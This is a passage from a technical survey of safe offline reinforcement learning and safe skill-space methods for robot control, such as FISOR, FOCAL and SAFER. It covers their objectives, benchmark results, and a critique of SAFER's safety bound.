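CPQ compares each action's accumulated cost with a limit. FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), from Zheng and colleagues, instead uses the worst future violation, $V_h^*$. Its hazard value $Q_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed at $a$. A value of zero or less again means the agent can still avoid every violation.

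Computing this exactly would require trying the actions. Offline, the critic learns from recorded transitions through the update

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\},$$

where $V_h(s')$ should be the lowest hazard value available in the next state. Taking the minimum over all possible actions would bring back the problem of out-of-distribution estimates in its most dangerous form, since the minimum would select whichever untried action the critic most underrates. Zheng and colleagues therefore fit $V_h$ to the recorded actions alone, with a lopsided error measure. With the weight of 0.9 that they use, an estimate that is too high for a recorded action incurs nine times the penalty of one that is equally far too low, so $V_h$ settles near the low end of the recorded hazard values. Statisticians call this expectile regression.

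An estimate "near the low end" can still be some way above the minimum. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same critic and sets $h$ to −1 on steps without cost and 25 on steps with any cost. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state keep the arm clear of the wall for good, with a hazard value of −1, and the other half lead straight into it, with a value of about 25. The fitted $V_h$ is then about 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible even though the data contain a safe way out. It would count as feasible only if nearly three quarters of the recorded actions were safe, so the estimate errs toward caution when safe actions are scarcer than that.

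Discounting has the opposite effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an inevitable collision $k$ steps away gives a hazard value of $26 \times 0.99^k - 1$, which drops below zero once $k$ exceeds 324. A horizon of 324 steps is ample for braking, but an AntVelocity episode lasts 1,000 steps.

### Reward where it is safe, caution elsewhere

With the hazard values in place, Zheng and colleagues no longer have to trade reward against cost in a single formula. The best policy under their objective is the data policy multiplied by a weight,

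$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, w(s,a),$$

and the weight depends on where the agent is:

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\!\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big)\, \mathbb{1}\{Q_h(s,a) \le 0\} & \text{in feasible states,} \\ \exp\!\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{in infeasible states.} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_r$ is an action's advantage, its estimated return minus the value of the state, and $A_h$ is the same difference for hazard. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how far the policy may move from the data.

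The exponential factor is the same one that made the arm's rare shortcut nearly certain under a KL penalty. The new indicator excludes unsafe actions, which the penalty did not do. A shortcut through clear air still gains probability in proportion to its reward, but one that drags the object up a glass wall has zero probability at every setting of $\alpha_1$. This depends on the hazard critic's accuracy, because an unsafe action wrongly rated at −0.5 passes the filter.

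In infeasible states, training ignores reward and favors actions with a lower hazard. The effect depends on how $h$ scores violations. When $h$ is 25 for every violation, a lower value means that the violation comes later, not that it is less severe. During a violation, every action has a value of exactly 25, so an accurate critic would not distinguish between actions and the policy would imitate the data. An $h$ that measured the depth or force of the violation would avoid this.

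FISOR represents the policy with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. Before each move, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest hazard value.

Zheng and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time. Replacing the hazard value with an ordinary estimate of accumulated cost lowered the reward on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, in one case from 0.73 to −0.33. On one drone task, it also raised the cost from 0.55 to 5.12 times the limit. Setting the weight to zero in infeasible states raised the cost on CarButton1 from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit. This increase probably overstates the benefit of minimizing hazard, since a zero weight also stops the policy from training in those states. But it shows that the agent enters them often enough for its behavior there to matter.

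### A gentler update and narrower sampling

Keswani and colleagues keep the two-part objective but change how the policy learns from the critics, because exponential weights can amplify errors in the estimated advantage. If these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the weight is $\exp(A/\tau)$, the weight's standard deviation is $\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2} - 1}$ times its mean. This ratio is 1.3 when $\sigma = \tau$ and 7.3 when $\sigma = 2\tau$, at which point a few transitions with large positive errors can dominate training. In practice, programmers cap the weights, which limits this effect but gives all actions at the cap the same weight.

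FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning) has no exponential weights. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder like the one in CPQ, but used to produce actions. For each recorded transition, training pulls the decoded action toward the recorded one and adds a small push from a single critic. If the state and the recorded action both have hazard values of zero or less, the push is toward higher return. If both values are positive, it is toward lower hazard. FOCAL leaves out the remaining transitions, such as a dangerous action recorded in a feasible state. The random part of the update grows in proportion to the critic's error instead of exponentially.

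Optimizing for reward can move an action out of the safe region. Keswani and colleagues bound how far this can move the target action used in training, but they note that the bound does not cover the actions the trained policy executes.

To act, FOCAL draws latent vectors from a normal distribution and decodes them. The standard deviation of the draws depends on the estimated danger:

$$\sigma_z(s) = \min\{1,\; \max\{0.1,\, -V_h(s)\}\}.$$

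In a state with no reachable violation, $V_h$ is −1 and the policy samples actions with their full spread. At $V_h = -0.4$ the spread is 0.4, and from −0.1 upward, including all infeasible states, it is 0.1, so near danger the policy stays with the most typical actions it has learned. It samples 16 candidates, discards those with a positive hazard value and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated return. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest hazard value.

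Adapting the sampling spread works better than sampling narrowly everywhere, although the latter is simpler. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43 times the limit, while the adaptive spread gave 0.80. On DroneRun, the cost rose from 0.80 to 1.33 as the fixed spread narrowed, perhaps because 16 nearly identical candidates give the filter little to choose from. The adaptive spread gave 0.58.

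FOCAL is also faster. A thousand steps of a walking task took 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 for FISOR, whose diffusion model has to run several times for each action. A robot that must react within a few milliseconds might be able to use FOCAL but not FISOR.

### Relatives from 2025 and 2026

LSPC (latent safety-constrained policy, 2025) also uses a variational autoencoder. It first learns a latent representation of safe behavior, then optimizes reward within it.

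Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) return to a limit on average cost in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. Their method, DRCORL, trains a diffusion model to imitate the recordings and penalizes a simpler, faster policy for its KL divergence from that model. When the update directions for raising reward and lowering cost conflict, the algorithm removes from each the component that opposes the other and averages what remains.

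Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the new policy's cost can exceed the data policy's. The bound grows with the square root of the divergence and is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of at most 1 per step and a divergence of 0.005 nats in each state, it permits an increase of at least 1,000 in discounted cost, although no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100. Even a tight bound would be relative to the data policy, which in DSRL usually exceeds the cost limit already.

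*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks lowering cost strictly above raising reward. Each round of training updates the policy first to lower cost, then to raise reward. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost during the reward update, which could otherwise undo the cost reduction. A version for several costs can rank them too, for instance by putting avoiding collisions above obeying traffic rules. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adapts reachability to tasks that allow some cost by making it depend on the cost budget. Like FISOR, it trains the cost critic, the reward critic and the policy separately.

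### How the methods compare

Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks. They trained each method three times per task and tested every trained policy for 20 episodes. The resulting 60 test episodes per entry are too few to reveal rare violations. The cost limits were strict, at 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two suites. Each pair of numbers below lists the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost.

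| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 |
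| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 |

BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier. COptiDICE reweights the recorded states and actions to satisfy a cost limit. CDT (constrained decision transformer) is a sequence model that takes a target return and a target cost as input and generates actions to match them.

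On the 24 tasks that both papers used, the table's averages for FISOR and the five older baselines are identical to those Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, so the agreement between the papers adds no independent evidence.

BCQ-Lag has a safety signal and a closeness constraint, yet it had a higher cost than plain imitation in all three suites. In one running task it earned slightly more reward than the best recording, but its cost was 57 times the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the safety critic. In ordinary offline learning, a small error in estimated return does little harm, but if a slight underestimate of cost puts the estimate under the limit, the penalty disappears and the policy is free to pursue reward.

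FISOR and FOCAL are the only methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. In the first two suites, FOCAL got clearly more reward than FISOR at about the same cost. On the driving tasks, it got no more reward and had almost three times the cost, so FISOR looks better there. Both also had the problem that CPQ had with the ant. On the two button tasks, their rewards were between −0.02 and 0.01, about as good as the worst recording.

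An average cost within the limit also hides some unsafe policies. FOCAL's normalized cost on CarGoal2 averages 0.65 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since cost is never negative, these figures are possible only if one run cost about 1.9 times the limit and the other two cost almost nothing. Training FOCAL once on that task would therefore carry perhaps a one in three chance of producing an unsafe policy. FOCAL's spreads on CarButton2 and three of the driving tasks are also too wide for all three runs to have stayed within the limit, as are FISOR's on CarGoal1 and Walker2dVelocity, a walking task.

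The methods are designed for zero violations from feasible states, and they do less well by that standard. FOCAL's average cost rounds to zero on 10 of the 26 tasks, and FISOR's does on 7.

Keswani and colleagues checked the hazard critic directly on three tasks where violations occurred. The critic had rated the executed action as safe in 12.5% of the steps that preceded a violation in the same episode on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Some of these actions may have been safe, with the mistake coming later. The critic also rated 22–32% of harmless steps as dangerous. Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in each individual state.

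### Imitating only the safe recordings

The imitation results in the table come from training on all the trajectories, including unsafe ones. A fairer test of the more elaborate methods is to compare them with imitation of only the trajectories that stay within the cost limit. Liu and colleagues tested this filtered imitation at looser limits, between 10 and 80 per episode, and averaged the results.

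Safe-only imitation had average costs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.58 times the limit in the three suites, compared with 3.03, 3.36 and 2.06 for imitation of all the data. Reward fell from 0.46, 0.64 and 0.42 to 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18. Liu and colleagues write that safe-only imitation kept cost under the limit on all tasks, but in their results it exceeded the limit on 7 of 38, and on two of those by a factor of more than three. It still did better than CPQ, which earned less reward in every suite and exceeded the limit on average in two of them. On these tasks, CPQ's errors outweighed the benefit of stitching together pieces of unsafe trajectories.

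A newer comparison found similar results. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) trained safe-only imitation five times on each of 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with cost limits of 20 or 25. Its average cost stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, compared with 5 for CDT, 4 for CPQ and 2 for COptiDICE, although those three methods use the cost of every step. Lowering CDT's target cost to a fifth of the limit did not make it safe on any of the eight tasks with goals or buttons.

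The averages again hide many episodes that exceed their cost limit. Pooling the test episodes of all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the chance of exceeding the limit at 24% for safe-only imitation and 63% for imitation of all the data. Safe-only imitation still fails partly because the filter admits every trajectory up to the limit, so a policy that copies episodes with costs just under it, such as 23 or 24, will sometimes exceed it with a cost of 26.

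It is better to filter whole trajectories than short segments. When Haroon and Fleming filtered segments, imitation was safe on only 2 of the 15 tasks, even with full cost labels. Avoiding a hazard takes many steps, and they argue that selecting or reweighting pieces of a trajectory breaks up the maneuver.

One method filters trajectories for safety without a cost function. A labeler compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one, and a network learns from these comparisons to score whole trajectories. The labeler then judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes is over or under the safety limit. A statistical test uses those judgments to find a score threshold above which, with 90% confidence, at most a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. If no threshold passes, the method reports this and uses a smaller, uncertified selection.

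This was also safe on 12 of 15 tasks, but the test certified a selection on only four. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people. After retraining on the certified selections for those four tasks, CDT stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. Two of the four were navigation tasks on which it had exceeded the limit by nearly half when trained on all the data.

The certificate covers only the data, so a policy trained on that data can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, a swimming robot with a speed limit, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them had a cost of 59 against a limit of 20. On two other tasks the recordings themselves seem to be the problem, since policies that imitated only the trajectories truly within the limit still exceeded it.

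*DexDICE* (2026) uses separate demonstrations for reward and safety. It learns from 10 high-reward trajectories, 10 safe ones and all the remaining unlabeled data. It requires the policy to stay within the range of situations that the safe examples cover, but does not match how often they visit each situation, because that would also copy their excessive caution. It met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a re-curated version of DSRL and had the highest reward of any safe method on 19.

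It is harder to say whether FISOR and FOCAL beat a simple filter, because Keswani and colleagues left safe-only imitation out of their comparison, and Haroon and Fleming left out FISOR and FOCAL. A filter would leave less data to imitate at the stricter limits. In three of the speed-limit datasets, fewer than 3% of the trajectories have zero cost, and the lowest-cost fifth have average costs between 10 and 19, above the limit of 10.

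Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL on only the lowest-cost fifth of the recordings. It remained safe on all three tasks, with zero cost, so the hazard critic could still find safe behavior in recordings that were slightly over the limit. Its reward hardly changed on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on the ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopper. Some of that loss may come from having a fifth as much data. The rest suggests that recordings of unsafe behavior are worth keeping when a cost signal marks what was unsafe.

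## Skill spaces trained on safe and unsafe examples

The offline methods above produce a finished policy for the task shown in their recordings. Skill methods use recordings of many earlier tasks to build a set of controls, which an agent then uses to learn an unrecorded task. The agent still learns by trial and error, so safety depends largely on what the robot does when the agent uses the controls more or less at random. Early skill methods aimed for controls that make learning fast. SAFER also learns from recordings of unsafe behavior, so that random choices seldom cause harm.

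### From motor commands to skills

SPiRL (skill-prior reinforcement learning) comes from Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. They cut recorded trajectories into short sequences of $H$ actions and trained three networks on them. The encoder and decoder work like those in CPQ's autoencoder, except that the latent vector $z$, with 10 components, stands for a whole sequence instead of a single action. The skill prior sees only the state in which the sequence began, and predicts which latent vectors the encoder would produce. All three learn by minimizing

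$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid a_{1:H}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid a_{1:H}) \,\|\, p(z \mid s_1)\big),$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the decoder's reconstruction, $q$ the encoder's output and $p$ the skill prior. The first two terms train the encoder and decoder, and the third trains only the prior. Its divergence becomes very large if the prior leaves out a skill that occurs in the recordings, so the prior learns to cover all of them.

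In a new task, the decoder stays fixed. A new policy chooses $z$ instead of motor commands, the robot executes the $H$ decoded actions, and the policy chooses again. Training maximizes reward minus $\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(z \mid s) \,\|\, p(z \mid s))$ and adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the divergence near a target. This is behavior regularization applied to skills, so it has the same weakness. Training can make a rare skill common if it earns a high reward, whether or not the skill is safe.

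Pertsch and colleagues recorded 85,000 trajectories in small random mazes and then gave the agent a larger maze, with a reward only at the goal. Their method, SPiRL, was the only one they tried that reached the goal. An agent that chose skills at random, without the prior, often ran into walls. Pertsch and colleagues suggested that priors learned from human demonstrations could keep a robot from endangering itself or people nearby while it explores, but they did not test this.

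SPiRL's decoder does not take the state as input, so the robot can't react to a hand that moves into its way until the action sequence ends. In *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the decoder is a small policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that receives the current state at every step, and the encoder takes both states and actions. Ajay and colleagues used the encoder to relabel a recorded dataset, replacing each segment with its latent vector and total reward, and then used CQL to train a policy to choose latent vectors. A policy that acts through such a decoder stays near the recorded behavior without a separate penalty.

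PARROT, the direct ancestor of SAFER, uses a different kind of decoder. Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, defined a skill as a single action and trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into actions. Their version, called real NVP, is a stack of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input vector in two and copies one part unchanged. It then shifts and scales the other part by amounts computed from the first part and the camera image. Every layer is easy to undo, so each action $a$ has exactly one latent vector $z = f^{-1}(a; s)$, and the flow gives its exact probability density (its likelihood):

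$$\ln p(a \mid s) = \ln p_Z(z) - \ln \left|\det \frac{\partial f(z; s)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

Here $p_Z$ is the standard normal density. The determinant, called the Jacobian term, measures how much the flow stretches the space around $z$. Where the flow stretches the space a lot, it spreads the same probability over more actions, so each action is less likely.

The training data were 50,000 simulated trajectories of 25 steps each, from a scripted controller with random variations. Singh and colleagues kept only trajectories that ended with an object grasped or moved. With the flow trained on these data, a random latent vector tends to make the arm reach for something. When given unfamiliar objects, the agent learned tasks that an ordinary learner starting from scratch never solved.

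Singh and colleagues also valued invertibility because it lets the agent perform any action, including ones that nobody recorded. This includes unsafe actions, since the command that cracks a glass wall also has a latent vector. In practice, unrecorded actions can be hard to find. A flow trained only on grasping did badly on tasks in which the arm had to put the object down, probably because no recording showed the gripper opening. The same effect might suppress unsafe actions, but Singh and colleagues left safe exploration to future work. According to *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024), much of the later work aimed to speed up learning, for instance by weighting several priors or planning with a model of what each skill does.

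### What safe recordings leave out

Slack and colleagues trained PARROT only on safe actions from successful trajectories, then computed the likelihood of held-out actions that included unsafe ones. Many unsafe actions still had high likelihoods. PARROT's agent begins by drawing latent vectors at random, so it tries high-likelihood actions first.

They explain this with a known problem of generative models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that a flow trained on photographs of celebrities gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from its training data, than to the celebrity photographs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the effect for real NVP. When they randomly paired an everyday photograph of the kind used in training with a picture of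 a house number, the flow gave the photograph the higher likelihood only 6% of the time. The flow had mostly learned to predict each pixel from its neighbors, which works just as well on house numbers.

This explanation doesn't apply to a robot arm, because PARROT's flow models a handful of motor commands and takes the camera image only as an input. On two datasets of physics measurements, which resemble motor commands more than images do, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a familiar point had a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one in 71–88% of pairs. That is far better than 6%, but many unfamiliar points still had high likelihoods.

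A more general argument from the same paper does apply here. Training raises the likelihood of the recorded points, but the likelihood of other points depends on how the network interpolates. For any trained model and any finite set of other points, there is another model that fits the recordings equally well and gives those points a high likelihood. The set may include collisions.

Flows tend to put probability between separate groups of data, which is especially relevant to safety. Suppose there is a post in the middle of the box, and the recorded arm passes it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The safe commands form two groups, and commands between them cause a collision. A flow starts from a normal distribution, which has a single peak, and deforms it continuously, so it has to put some probability in the gap, as *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*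 (2019) points out. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows a real NVP with eight coupling layers that joined separate peaks with a thin filament of probability. The filament could in principle be arbitrarily thin, but *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains that this would take enormous stretching, and a trained flow can stretch only so far. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes such bridges in newer generators, specifically flow matching and some diffusion models.

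### How SAFER learns from unsafe examples

SAFER is designed for a harder setting than most methods in the previous section. The recordings come from many tasks, and every step is labeled safe or unsafe. In the new task, the agent receives a reward but no cost signal, so its only information about safety is in the skill space.

Slack and colleagues added a second input, the safety variable $c$, to PARROT's flow. A single camera image may not show everything that makes an action dangerous. For instance, the gripper might hide an object to avoid that was visible a moment earlier. A transformer, a network for reading sequences, therefore takes the last 16 images, denoted $\Lambda$, and outputs a normal distribution $q(c \mid \Lambda)$ over the eight numbers that make up $c$. These numbers have no preset meaning, and the network learns to encode whatever helps the flow distinguish safe actions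 from unsafe ones.

Training maximizes what they call the contrastive objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\big[\ln p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \ln p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda) \,\|\, p(c)\big).$$

The first term raises the likelihood of recorded safe actions, and the second lowers the likelihood of recorded unsafe ones. The third keeps the safety variable $c$ near a fixed distribution $p(c)$. Training quickly diverged when this third term was removed and $c$ was treated as an ordinary vector.

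The derivation begins with a constraint that an unsafe action should rarely have a likelihood above some threshold. Markov's inequality turns this into a penalty on the average likelihood of unsafe actions, and Slack and colleagues then replaced the likelihood with its logarithm for numerical stability. They still call the result a lower bound on the original objective, but taking the logarithm breaks the bound. It also changes the training, because the penalty no longer fades as the likelihood approaches zero and instead rewards further decreases without limit. They had to clip the updates and freeze the unsafe term whenever it began to diverge.

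The experiments tried two tiny values of the weight $\lambda$, 0.0001 and 0.00001. To see their effect in an idealized case, suppose the flow could set the probability of every action freely. Let $w_s(a)$ and $w_u(a)$ be an action's share of the safe and of the unsafe recordings in some situation. The objective is then a sum of terms $(w_s(a) - \lambda w_u(a)) \ln p(a)$. An action with a positive net weight gets a probability proportional to that weight, and one with a negative net weight gets a probability of zero. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, an action that is 100 times as common among the unsafe recordings as among the safe ones keeps 99% of its weight. It would disappear only if it were more than 10,000 times as common.

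The objective mainly removes actions that are almost always unsafe given the network's inputs, which is probably why the safety variable matters so much. If a nudge to the left touches the wall in one box but not in another, and the current image looks the same in both, the nudge stays likely. Once the safety variable distinguishes the boxes, the nudge is always unsafe in one of them, and the objective can remove it there. When Slack and colleagues trained without the safety variable, the success rate never exceeded 10% on either of the two tasks they tried, and there were many violations.

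In the new task, the flow and the safety network stay fixed. At each step, the safety network computes the mean of $c$ from the recent images, the new policy chooses $z$, and the arm executes $f(z; s, c)$. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trains the policy on reward alone.

### A bound on the latent action

Since the flow is invertible, any recorded unsafe action still has a latent vector that the policy could choose. SAFER therefore limits every component of $z$ to the range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$. To find $\eta$, Slack and colleagues convert all recorded actions to latent vectors, start with a very wide range, and shrink it until unsafe actions make up no more than a chosen share of the actions inside it.

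The paper's Proposition 4.2 states that for some $\eta$, every action inside the range is safe, in every state and for every value of $c$. Any policy trained within that range would then be safe, whatever its reward. The proof, in Appendix B, has two premises.

The first premise is that every state offers at least one safe action. This is a strong premise because it implies that the arm can always avoid violating the constraint, which makes every state feasible. The arm that was moving too fast to stop before the wall is a counterexample. Slow arms with strong motors come closer to meeting the premise.

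The second premise is that the flow is optimal for the contrastive objective, and that in every state, every safe action is therefore much more likely than every unsafe one. But the objective has no finite optimum, because it rewards ever lower likelihoods for unsafe actions. It also covers only recorded actions, while the premise includes safe actions and kinds of accident that aren't in the data. And a smooth density can't be much higher just inside a boundary than just outside it, so the premise fails for actions that barely touch the wall.

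Even if both premises hold, the last step of the proof leaves out the Jacobian term. That step concludes that unsafe actions must lie farther from zero because latent vectors near zero have the highest density and unsafe actions are much less likely than safe ones. But an action can be unlikely either because its latent vector is far from zero or because the flow stretches the space around that vector.

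The post in the box gives a counterexample. Let the sideways command run from $-1$ to $1$, and let every command between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ hit the post. The flow makes the commands on either side equally likely and stretches the latent axis 100-fold across the gap. The unsafe commands then have a density of about 0.004 and the safe ones a density of about 1, so every safe command is some 250 times as likely as every unsafe one. (A real flow is smooth, so its density would change quickly near the edges of the post instead of jumping.) But a continuous invertible function of one variable keeps points in order. The commands between left and right have latent values between those for left and right, and by symmetry $z = 0$ sends the arm straight into the post. The unsafe commands occupy the latent values from $-0.005$ to $0.005$, and tightening the bound around them makes matters worse:

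| Bound $\eta$ | Share of random draws that hit the post |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 100% |

Contrastive training would lower the likelihood of hitting the post, but with a single command it could do so only by stretching the gap further. This would narrow the strip of unsafe values but leave it at the center.

Trained flows behave like this. In *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space*, Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023) fitted a flow to points in two separate crescents. The flow divided the latent space into two regions, one for each crescent, with a strip between them that the Jacobian term made unlikely. They also prove that the stretching must grow without limit as a flow approaches a distribution with separate pieces. They relate the division to the geometric problem of cutting up a normal distribution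 along the shortest boundary. For two equal halves, the answer is a straight cut through the center. With unequal groups the cut moves to one side, and with several action dimensions a flow can bend it, so the premises allow the center to be unsafe but don't require it.

Two latent vectors with likelihoods $p_s$ (safe) and $p_u$ (unsafe) and stretching factors $J_s$ and $J_u$ satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z_u\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_s\|^2 = \ln\frac{p_s}{p_u} - \ln\frac{J_u}{J_s}.$$

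The unsafe vector is farther out only if the likelihoods differ by a larger factor than the stretching does. In the post example, the two factors nearly cancel, and the small difference leaves the unsafe vector slightly closer in. If the flow only shifted its inputs and never scaled them, the stretching would be constant and the proof would hold. But its density would have only one peak, like the normal distribution it started from, so it could not make both routes around the post likely while keeping the collision unlikely.

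A simpler repair would be to reject any action whose likelihood is below a threshold and leave its latent vector alone. The second premise is about the likelihood of actions, which a flow computes exactly. This repair works perfectly in the post example, but it still depends on the premise, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a reason to doubt that likelihood is the right measure. Even under a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Whether a collision counts as unlikely can therefore depend on whether the programmer expresses motor commands as speeds or as logarithms of speeds, even though the physical collision is the same.

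Even a correct proof for each state would not guarantee a single $\eta$ that works for all states, because the ranges that work might shrink toward zero across infinitely many of them. In practice, Slack and colleagues accept a small share of unsafe actions and check the bound by experiment. They set it to admit 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% unsafe actions, drew random actions within each bound on the evaluation tasks, and found that the observed shares matched these targets well. On Task 5, a very tight bound led to few violations and few successes, so the center seems to hold safe but useless actions on that task.

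But a trained policy chooses actions for their reward, not at random, so it would spend all its time in an unsafe 15% of the range if those actions earned the most. The percentage also depends on how many accidents the dataset contains. If a range holds 85 safe and 15 unsafe recordings, deleting half of the unsafe ones lowers the measured unsafe share from 15% to about 8% without making the arm any safer.

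### Results on the grasping tasks

Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated grasping tasks, each with its own object and container, and recorded a million steps using PARROT's scripted controller with added random noise. They evaluated on six of the harder tasks. It is unclear whether the recordings included those six, so the results may overstate how well the skills transfer to new containers. The agent trained for 50,000 steps on each task, with a reward of $-1$ on every step until the object was out of the container. The bound allowed at most 15% of actions to be unsafe.

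The table lists success rates and the number of violations during training. A violation is a step on which the arm touched the box. The figures after "±" are standard deviations.

| Task | SAC, no prior | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 2,045 ± 236 | 0% / 6,332 ± 3,026 | 21.0% / 610 ± 184 |
| 2 | 0% / 876 ± 117 | 12.8% / 307 ± 291 | 87.4% / 51 ± 61 |
| 3 | 0% / 1,055 ± 216 | 25.7% / 13 ± 21 | 89.3% / 10 ± 14 |
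| 4 | 0% / 2,736 ± 147 | 16.1% / 541 ± 461 | 28.1% / 455 ± 470 |
| 5 | 0% / 2,188 ± 405 | 33.9% / 2,414 ± 314 | 54.4% / 1,707 ± 292 |
| 6 | 2.3% / 756 ± 293 | 6.3% / 932 ± 844 | 83.3% / 7 ± 9 |
| All six | 0.4% / 9,656 | 15.8% / 10,539 | 60.6% / 2,840 |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the most successes on every task. In total, it caused 73% fewer violations than PARROT and 71% fewer than learning with no prior. The improvement over no prior is probably larger than it looks, because the agent without a prior almost never lifted anything out and so had fewer chances to scrape the sides.

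The number of violations varies widely by task. SAFER touched the box 7 times on Task 6 and 1,707 times on Task 5, and Task 5 accounts for 60% of its violations. PARROT's total depends just as heavily on Task 1. Excluding that task lowers SAFER's reduction in violations relative to PARROT from 73% to 47%, and the standard deviations are too large to distinguish the two methods on Tasks 3 and 4. PARROT also touched the box less often than the agent with no prior on Tasks 2, 3 and 4, so a prior trained on safe data alone is sometimes much better than none.

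The paper's text gives SAFER's success rate as at least 60% on Tasks 2 and 5, but its results table gives 54.4% for Task 5. With either figure, SAFER still outperforms the version it is being compared with, which never exceeded 10%.

The 15% bound had little visible effect on these numbers. The highest contact rate in the table was PARROT's on Task 1, where it touched the box on 12.7% of steps. SAFER's average was just under 1%. All three methods would have met the guarantee, so it does little to show which of them is safe.

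Two further baselines help show where the improvement came from. One used SAFER's architecture, including the safety variable, but was trained only on safe and successful data. The agent trained with it touched the box 18,481 times over the six tasks, more than with PARROT and almost twice as often as the agent with no prior. This is the best evidence that SAFER needs the unsafe examples and that the extra network alone doesn't help. However, Slack and colleagues describe a bound on latent actions only for SAFER, which may account for some of the difference.

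The other baseline used SAFER's own flow. It executed a random action from the flow on 90% of steps and followed an ordinary SAC policy on the rest. It had the most violations, 23,100, or 7.7% of steps, and succeeded less than 2% of the time. It probably sampled from the whole latent distribution, without the bound. The skill space is evidently not safe in itself, so SAFER's low counts must be due in large part to the bound, to the policy that learned to use the skills, or to both. That policy received no cost signal, but it was penalized for every step, so lifting without a scrape may have earned more reward.

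When Slack and colleagues added unsafe steps from successful trajectories to PARROT's training data, PARROT caused more safety violations and succeeded less often, because it learns to imitate every recording.

### Where the unsafe examples come from

SAFER's main practical limitation is that it needs labeled examples of accidents. These were easy to collect in the simulator because the noisy scripted controller bumped into boxes on its own and the software recorded every contact. On a physical robot, each example is a real collision, and nobody would want to collect even one example of some kinds of harm. Slack and colleagues also warn that a small or badly labeled dataset could make the skills worse.

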